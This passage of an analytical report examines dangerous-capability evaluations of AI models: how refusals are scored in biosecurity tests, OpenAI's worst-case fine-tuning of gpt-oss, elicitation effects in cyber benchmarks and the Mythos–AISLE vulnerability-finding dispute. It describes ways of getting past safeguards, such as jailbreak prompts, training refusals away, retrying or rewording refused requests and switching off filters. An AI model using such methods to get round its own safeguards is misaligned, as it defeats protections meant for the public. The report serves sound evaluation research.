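Opus drops from first to last among these three models. If it had attempted everything, its score could have been anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00, a range that includes the other two models' published scores. Liu and colleagues mark its result as low-confidence for this reason.

The riskiest of the three tasks was getting DNA orders past synthesis companies' checks for dangerous sequences. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time and so have no score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.78, but it may not be the most capable model at this task, since three leading rivals are missing from the comparison. The models that did attempt the task did worse on it overall than on the other two.

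Retrying refused tasks, as *PentestEval* does in cybersecurity, recovers some of the missing data. Both LatchBio and Liu and colleagues saw models refuse a task in one run and attempt it in another. But a filter triggered by the text of a request may well block the same text again. The tasks that get through on a second or third try are likely to be borderline, so the most dangerous ones would still be missing. Testers could reword the request, but then the two models would no longer be doing quite the same task, and one would have had extra elicitation.

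All of these rules work only if testers can tell a refusal from an answer. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models sometimes hedged but still gave partial help with the riskiest prompts, which a yes-or-no count can't capture. A service may also reroute a flagged request to another model, as Fable 5's does, and a tester who misses the switch will credit the answer to the wrong model.

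### The same model name on a different date

Testers who use one rule can still get different results from the same model on different days. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July with the same questions and grading.

| Model | High-risk questions refused, May | High-risk questions refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
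| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Each figure averages ten attempts at every question, so chance is unlikely to explain changes of 12 to 28 points. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says the changes happened over three months, but its run dates are only about five to seven weeks apart. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July were blocks at Google's interface, compared with none in May, which suggests that Google had added a filter and may not have changed the model.

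Changes this large could reverse a ranking. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 can each solve 80% of a set of dangerous tasks and refuse them at the rates in the table. With refusals scored as zero, Gemini would lead by 44% to 26% in May and trail by 21% to 38% in July, though neither model's ability had changed. Scores on benign tasks would probably have changed much less, since the four models' answer rates on benign questions changed by only about two points.

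A change in the model could also be the cause. When LatchBio retested Grok 4.6, it found that the version then available was much better than earlier versions of the same name at refusing disguised threats while still doing routine work. Nearly all of that version's refusals came from the model itself.

Developers already use these scores to rank their own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the model Beam a score of 64.6% on BioTIER's high-risk questions, second among 13 models. GPT-5.5 scored higher than that in May and lower in July. Marshall and colleagues warn that such changes complicate any direct comparison between models tested on different days, so reports of refusal rates should include the test date as well as the model name.

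### Results before and after safeguards

In 2025, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI proposed that developers run their tests for dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that refuses nothing, then on the version with safeguards, and report both results. The first test would measure ability on the tasks that the released model refuses. No method of scoring refusals can measure that ability. Where publication would be risky, the developer would give the details to approved government bodies in confidence. Government agencies would also get access to the version without safeguards so that they could check the developer's claims.

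They had no access to such versions, so their case study used a substitute. They gave four models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o turn the questions into open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Dangerous requests answered |
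|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The knowledge test alone makes o1 look as dangerous as GPT-4o, while the refusal test alone makes it look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored much lower on knowledge. When both results are considered, o1 is a model its developer might offer through a controlled service while guarding the weights closely, and GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards. These verdicts depend on cut-offs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls arbitrary. GPT-4o's 50% compliance rate comes from only 39 requests, so it has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, but it is still well above the rates of the other three models. The bigger weakness is that multiple-choice questions test knowledge, while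 the LatchBio and SecureBio agent tests require a model to carry out work.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates a model's knowledge, its resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of the answers it gives. A refusal rate alone would not show whether a model that refuses most requests gives usable help on the few it answers.

The proposal may be impractical because a version without refusals may not exist. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, which leaves no earlier version to test. The developer would then have to make a "helpful-only" model specially for the test, and the extra training could change more than refusals. Bowen and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, whose helpful-only versions refused far less and kept their accuracy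 on the chemistry questions. Those results don't establish that a helpful-only agent would do equally well on a long laboratory task.

Making such a version also creates a security risk, because it would be an attractive target for theft. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage this risk.

Even when developers have such versions, they may not be comparable across companies. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's tests "without guardrails" still ran into refusals, and that Anthropic had not defined how often its "low-refusal" models refused. An outside tester may be able to remove only some causes of refusal. CAISI, for example, got filters switched off, but the models' trained refusals remained. Switching off the filter on a model like GPT-5.5 would remove the main source of refusals in LatchBio's test, but the model itself might then decline some of the tasks that the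 filter had blocked.

The definition from Bowen and colleagues suggests that a version without safeguards should do at least as well as the released model on uncontroversial tasks, which neither version refuses. If a test shows that it does worse, the developer has changed more than the refusals, and that version's score on the dangerous tasks may be too low.

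## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and unequal effort in testing

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or stop people from training it further, so tests of the released version reveal little about what a determined attacker could make of it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss-120b further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

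Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was unequal. They gave gpt-oss training and tools that the Chinese models did not get, much as a drug company might test its own drug at the best dose against a low dose of a rival's. But a drug company wants its drug to do better, whereas OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and a strong result would have weakened the case for release.

### What each model received

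In the extra training, Wallace and colleagues first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking challenges with a command line and a browser. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

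| Model | Extra training | Browsing in biology tests | Refusals in biology tests | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Against refusals, then in biology or hacking | Yes | Trained away | 12 attempts per challenge |
| o3 | Against refusals, for biology only | Yes | Trained away | 12 attempts per challenge |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | None | Only through a stand-in | Jailbreak prompts | Not tested |
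| Kimi K2 | None | No | Jailbreak prompts | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Thinking | None | No | Jailbreak prompts | Not tested |

A model passed a hacking challenge if any of its 12 attempts worked. The team used the ordinary version of o3 for the cybersecurity tests, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. In a separate set of tests with SecureBio, the stand-in for DeepSeek was Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently combined DeepSeek R1 with web access. Those tests finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out.

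OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the differences in browsing and discloses the jailbreak prompts, which an earlier version left out. The prompts matter because a jailbroken model may still omit part of an answer, while retraining removes the tendency to withhold it. On one set of questions, Wallace and colleagues also sampled the rival models repeatedly to get past refusals.

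### The biology and cyber scores

OpenAI used four main biology tests. One asks multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Another asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find mistakes in published laboratory procedures, and TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that scientists wrote for the test and never put online. The scores are percentages:

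| Test | gpt-oss, refusals removed | gpt-oss, fully trained, browsing | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | o3, refusals removed, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 67.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 |
| Long answers | 62.5 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 |

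The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give them. Removing the refusals raised its score to 62.5 without any training in biology.

The fully trained gpt-oss trailed o3 by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. On tacit knowledge they were about a point apart, but OpenAI's documents differ on which was ahead. It was gpt-oss in the text by Wallace and colleagues and o3 in the model card. In SecureBio's tests, the fully trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek stand-in.

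The cyber tests included professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain from the extra training was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, where a model must combine several steps into a full attack, every model scored zero without hints.

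Training against refusals couldn't help here, because gpt-oss had never refused a cyber task. The browser didn't help much either, since the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, such as having the model propose several next steps and pick the best, but none added more than four points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code offline might manage that many, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

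Many failures came from mismanaged time limits, garbled tool calls and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues attribute these to the model's limited general ability as an agent. The harness could also have caused some of them. The team describes its harness as simple and cites work in which more elaborate ones raised scores. The cyber result is therefore a less convincing upper limit than the biology result.

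### Which way the unequal effort pushes

Putting more effort into gpt-oss than into o3 was the cautious choice. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", which in biology means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. If gpt-oss still performs worse than o3 after the extra training, an attacker with fewer resources is unlikely to make it much more capable. If gpt-oss had performed better, it would have been unclear whether the model or the extra effort was responsible.

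The same unequal effort exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what existing open-weight models can do, most clearly on tacit knowledge. With refusals removed and no browser, gpt-oss scored 67.0, slightly below the other three open-weight models. With full training and a browser, it scored 75.7, the highest of the four. Adding the browser alone raised the score to 75.4, which is nearly all of the gain.

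If Kimi K2 had gained the same 8.7 points, it would have scored about 83, ahead of o3 and above the 80% that a panel of experts achieved by taking its most common answer. Nobody ran that test, and the gain might not carry over. But a higher score for Kimi K2 would have made gpt-oss look like an even smaller addition, so this objection doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion about its own release. The same table would be less reliable for a government judging how dangerous Kimi K2 could become, because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, they are underestimating the rivals' worst case.

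OpenAI also made a more even comparison, between the released gpt-oss without browsing and the other open-weight models. On most tests, at least one of the others scored about as well or better. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where the released gpt-oss beat all three by a statistically significant margin. Extra effort doesn't explain that lead, so the release probably did advance open-weight models a little in that area.

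One choice had the opposite effect and made gpt-oss appear to add less. The biology tests compared it with a version of o3 that had no refusals and was never available to the public. That version is a reasonable comparator for deciding whether gpt-oss reaches High, but it is less suitable for measuring marginal risk, because a real attacker would have to get past o3's safeguards, while anyone can retrain gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues defend the choice as an estimate of what attackers could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a dangerous request into harmless parts. If attackers can't do that reliably, the comparison understates what gpt-oss adds.

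The list of comparison models also changed during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the fully trained gpt-oss. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking after they came out. It was right to include them, since anyone could download them, but the same model would have looked like a bigger step if OpenAI had finished the study before they appeared. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level this way even if each adds little to the last. Any rule that judges a model by its marginal risk has the same weakness.

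For cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparator. The results support the claim that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than o3, but they don't measure how it compared with other open-weight models.

### The outside reviewers

OpenAI asked for outside reviews of the method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones.

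METR's own account (2025) covers 17 of the recommendations. METR's reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask them whether it should release the model. They pressed for stronger elicitation, and OpenAI did much of what they asked. It added training on faulty laboratory procedures, replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and separated refusals from real failures in its results.

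OpenAI told METR less about what counts as High. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The case that o3 was below High therefore depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them.

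This weakens the argument from o3. A score below o3's is reassuring only if o3 itself is safely below the threshold, and outsiders can't check where the threshold is. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. METR removed a passage at OpenAI's request about how an earlier draft of the study had differed on the thresholds.

OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to run every test with a stronger harness, which picks the best of several outputs. OpenAI expected little gain from this. Another was to stop using ProtocolQA in its thresholds, but OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

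The remaining one concerned marginal risk. A reviewer wanted a combined score that would count closed models' refusals as zero and substitute answers from a model that didn't refuse. This could have shown how much an open-weight model helps someone whose requests closed models refuse. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless proxies for dangerous work, so the score would reveal little about malicious tasks. That is a fair point about the tests, but it doesn't settle how much an open-weight model would help such a person.

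### How much effort can change a score

The extra effort raised gpt-oss's score by about nine points on tacit knowledge and by almost nothing in cybersecurity. Extra effort has made a far bigger difference in other cases.

In the best-known example, Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in small programs. The model received the source code and had to reply immediately with an input that would break the program, without running anything or writing out its reasoning. Scores were very low, and Meta's team concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

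Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, reran two groups of these tests in a harness called Naptime. It gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts, allowed it up to 16 steps per attempt, and checked its answers automatically. These are the scores on buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory:

| Model | Meta's method, 1 attempt | Meta's method, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
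|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Meta had originally reported a score of 5% for GPT-4 Turbo, and the same model later scored 100%. Tools mattered more than repetition, since one attempt with Naptime scored far higher than 20 attempts without it.

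The table also shows that weak elicitation can make unequal models look equal. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo were one point apart with Meta's method and one attempt, but 79 points apart with Naptime and 20 attempts. Weak elicitation may also explain part of the wider gap. Smaller models had trouble chaining many tool calls reliably, but Glazunov and Brand also think their own prompt held these models back significantly because it never mentioned exploiting a vulnerability. When they added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

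More effort can also inflate a score. On the other group of tests, which covered memory corruption, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that an unintended flaw made some of the programs easy to crash. After they removed the flaw, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Meta's tests couldn't have detected a dangerous model if there had been one. That doesn't mean GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous at hacking, and Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress to be of much use to security researchers. Researchers have since moved on to testing models on real software. By June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had spent months writing about models' cyber abilities, mostly using flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about.

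Two testers can also get very different scores from the same model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, but METR had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but allows that there may have been a good reason for it.

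The rule for counting attempts can matter as much as the testing. Stein-Perlman notes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Whether to allow one attempt or several depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily check the results gets many tries, as when searching for software flaws offline.

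A single setting can reverse a ranking. The gpt-oss models have three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much a model writes before it answers. OpenAI tested both sizes without tools on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The larger model scored 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort. The smaller model scored 91.7% at high effort, so it would beat the larger one by 41 points if a tester ran the larger one at low effort. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the larger model's scores varied less, from 47.9% at low effort to 62.4% at high effort.

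Larger token budgets raised scores in AISI's cyber tests, but extra compute doesn't help on every task. When Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology question and took the most common answer, the scores did not improve. Testers therefore can't correct for weak elicitation by adding a standard number of points, and have to try each method on each model.

According to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), Anthropic's engineers found that changing the hardware setup alone could also shift AI agents' scores on programming tests by up to six percentage points. Six points is often more than the gap between the top-ranked models, and is twice the gap between o3 and gpt-oss on the professional hacking challenges.

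## Small open models against Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI's gpt-oss models came up again in April 2026 in an argument over whether Anthropic had good reason to withhold a much more capable model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them. Anthropic said it had no plans for a general release because it wanted defenders to repair important systems before similar models became common. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

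Within two days the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, had "recovered much of the same analysis". But AISLE had given its models a much easier task than Mythos had. Many commentators still took the report to mean that the small models matched Mythos. If anyone could download a model that could do the same work, withholding Mythos would protect nobody.

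Anthropic loosened the restriction in stages. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a week later the company released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and kept Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for approved users.

### What each model had to do

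*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's search. Anthropic put a project's source code in an isolated container and ran Mythos there in the Claude Code harness, with a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then examined different files, starting with the highest-rated. Each agent could run the program, add debugging code and test its guesses. A final agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

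The dispute centred on two of the results. Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that can give an attacker full control of a file server, and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first request. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

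AISLE started from the published flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, explains that the company cut out the function (a self-contained block of code) that held each flaw and sent it to eight models in a single request. The models had no tools and could not run anything. The FreeBSD prompt added context, including which value came from the network, and the OpenBSD prompt included a hint about the kind of error to consider. AISLE had no results for Mythos on these prompts, so it compared the eight models' answers with Anthropic's account of a different task.

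### AISLE's results

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. Because every model passed, the test can't rank them or show how far any of them is behind Mythos.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

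After AISLE published, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then tested both versions and added the results to his post on 9 April. Six models completed three runs on each:

| Model | Runs reporting a flaw, original function | Runs reporting a flaw, repaired function |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
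| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models were right in all 18 runs on the flawed code and wrong in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. The last three models in the table reported a flaw in every run, so their warnings could not help anyone tell the two versions apart. Fort accepted that such a model would overwhelm software maintainers with false reports.

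AISLE also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their plans were plausible, but none included the method Mythos had used to get around the main obstacle. AISLE did not build or run an exploit, so this part of the study tested only whether models can discuss exploits sensibly. Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos rested heavily on the model's ability to write working exploits. In one experiment on known Firefox flaws, Mythos produced 181 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

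### Semgrep gives the models whole files

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested how much the narrowing had helped. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published on 17 April, the company ran three flagship models and two open ones eight times each on both flaws. In one condition it gave the model the whole file containing the flaw, and in the other only the function. It simply asked the model to find the vulnerability.

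No model gave a fully correct account of either flaw from the whole file. Semgrep concluded that models find these flaws reliably only with "extremely revealing hints". Its detailed scores also record partial successes. This table counts the runs, out of eight, in which the model's main finding was the right one and it explained at least part of how the flaw worked:

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
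|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Showing the models only the right function raised the number of successful runs from 3 in 80 to 57 in 80. DeepSeek's figures are the least certain, because Semgrep's text doesn't match its run-by-run scores for FreeBSD, and because DeepSeek described the flaw in at least one OpenBSD run and then called the code safe. Gemini named the right function in all eight FreeBSD runs, which means little because it was shown only that function, and it didn't explain the mechanism.

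Semgrep's marking was strict. On FreeBSD, no model earned full marks even when given the function, so the result that none found the bug partly reflects the marking standard. The change between the two conditions is better evidence, because Semgrep applied the same standard to both.

Eight runs are also too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten would fail eight times in a row about 43% of the time. Semgrep notes that ten runs of a cheap model may still make financial sense. Semgrep didn't test Mythos, so the results don't show how often Mythos would have succeeded when given the same file.

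### Recognising a flaw and discovering one

Someone searching for an unknown flaw doesn't know which function to show the model, so the model's answers on safe code matter as much as its answers on flawed code. The part of FreeBSD that AISLE later scanned has about 35,000 files. Suppose 20 of them contain a serious flaw and a model flags all 20. If it also flags two-thirds of the safe files, the rate at which AISLE's six models flagged the repaired function, it produces about 23,300 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for every real flaw. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would produce about 350, or 17 for every real flaw, and a small team could check them all. The model would score 100% at either rate on a test that uses only flawed functions.

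The two-thirds false-alarm rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because the repaired function differs from a dangerous one by a single check and Fort thinks his prompt encouraged the models to report something. The true rate for gpt-oss-120b is also unclear. It made no mistakes in three runs, but a model that raised false alarms half the time would do the same one time in eight.

The hint in the OpenBSD prompt was another form of help. That flaw has three parts, and the hint pointed to the way the code compares numbers that have wrapped round past their maximum. Without the hint, Semgrep's models identified this part in only 4 of 40 runs, even when they had the right function, but identified another part, the missing check, in 32. AISLE's hint therefore gave away the part that models most often missed, yet only two of AISLE's eight models fully worked it out.

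AISLE's count of 12 false alarms in 18 runs isn't directly comparable with the available figures for Mythos. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in April that Anthropic had not said how often Mythos wrongly flagged safe code. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a partial answer. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and agreed with the high or critical rating for 62.4%. These percentages cover only flaws that Mythos reported, while AISLE's figure comes from raw answers about a function picked because it was safe. Mythos might also raise false alarms on that function.

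### AISLE's reply

Fort's main answer is that real systems, including Anthropic's, always narrow the search before a model studies the code closely. This is true, but Anthropic's ranking only gets an agent to a file, and the agent must still find the function and the error. The models in Semgrep's test started with the correct file and mostly failed. In AISLE's first study, people who knew the answer did the rest of the narrowing before the models started.

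AISLE soon supplied some of the missing evidence. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner, nano-analyzer, which processes each file in a codebase separately. A cheap model writes a security briefing on the file, looks for flaws using prompts tuned to common memory errors, and reviews its findings over several rounds. AISLE tested six models on the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. All six found the flaw in at least one of three runs, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4 found it in all three.

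GPT-5.4 had given only a partial answer in two of eight runs on Semgrep's whole-file test. The harness probably explains much of the improvement, as it did in Project Zero's Naptime tests. But Semgrep and AISLE marked answers differently, and AISLE knew which flaw it wanted the scanner to catch.

The scanner also reduced false alarms. The six models reported the old flaw in the repaired file in only one of 18 runs, not counting any false alarms about other parts of the file. gpt-oss-20b had been wrong about the repaired function every time. With the scanner, it was right every time, although it missed the real flaw in one of three runs.

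AISLE then scanned the 35,000 FreeBSD files with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. AISLE's staff used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, and Fort says "a number" were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. Model fees for all of AISLE's work that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, were under $100.

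This was real discovery, because nobody had told the model where to look. But it is weaker evidence for small open models, since GPT-5.4-nano is closed. The open models detected the 26-year-old bug only when AISLE later gave them the file containing it. Fort also doesn't report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw, the harder of Anthropic's two examples.

AISLE's commercial system has a longer record. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* counts three FreeBSD security advisories credited to AISLE in April 2026. Anthropic had two that month and one in March, for the flaw described in its Mythos announcement. In Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the company claims to have found 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws disclosed over three releases of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. The projects' maintainers confirmed these flaws, so there is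 little doubt that AISLE's system works.

The tallies are less useful for ranking AISLE against Mythos, because each company chose where to look and for how long, and both had findings they couldn't yet disclose. The order of the searches also matters. Fort points out that a Mythos scan of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, reported five confirmed issues, of which only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. But Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says that AISLE's tool and several others had already scanned the code, which left less for Mythos to find. By contrast, AISLE found its three flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had searched.

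Fort claims more broadly that an ordinary model can find serious flaws if the software around it has enough security expertise built in. The record supports this, but it does not show that a small open model can replace Mythos, because AISLE's commercial system has used many models, including Anthropic's.

Better evidence about open models comes from Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998. Writing for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes running his own harness on the old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 later confirmed it by running tests, with some manual steering. Provos already knew the flaw was there, so this was only partly a discovery. He then used GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, which found an unknown 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library without steering. He used Opus 4.7 to judge how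 serious it was. A smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, couldn't run the workflow at all, so the quality of the model still mattered. GLM 5.1 ran on its developer's servers, not on a workstation.

This means that expert teams could already find serious flaws without Mythos, though restricting it could still slow down people who lack that expertise. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. AISLE did not test anything comparable. Fort concedes that Mythos may be ahead in writing exploits, but notes that AISI later found GPT-5.5 at a similar level on its cyber tests.

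### Who gained, and how the claim spread

All three companies had a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic priced Mythos at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6, and soon launched its own code-scanning product. Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, although holding it back loses sales. *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier, 2026) calls the announcement "very much a PR play".

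AISLE sells a system that can run on many models, and it would be harder to sell if customers could get the same results by pointing one frontier model at their code. Semgrep makes conventional tools for picking out suspicious code, so it stands to benefit from its advice to use such tools before asking a model about the code. Semgrep admitted that this result was "not unwelcome".

People who repeated AISLE's result often left out the isolated functions and the hints. Schneier wrote on 13 April that AISLE had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models, though he did distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it. Four days later he and Lie repeated the claim in a newspaper essay that argued for outside audits and eventual regulation. The description of his later interview in The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* went further, calling many smaller models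 "just as capable". AISLE co-hosted a public event with Schneier in Prague that June, according to Bouček's *Bruce Schneier* (2026), but that is not evidence that AISLE influenced what he wrote in April.

One study also came to look like several. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* lists a statement by the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, then Fort's experiment and Schneier's verdict, as if they were separate findings. A reader pointed out in the comments that the Hugging Face statement quoted AISLE's study. Schneier's posts relied on the same study. FinTech Global's *AISLE emerges from stealth with AI-native cyber platform* names Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face among AISLE's investors. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the study an "independent analysis".

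In *The jagged frontier of AI security*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz repeated the "eight for eight" result and added that cheaper models raised fewer false alarms than many expensive ones. The second claim was based on a test of one short piece of harmless Java code, which gpt-oss-20b judged correctly and gpt-oss-120b did not. AISLE first ran that test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 has since passed it.

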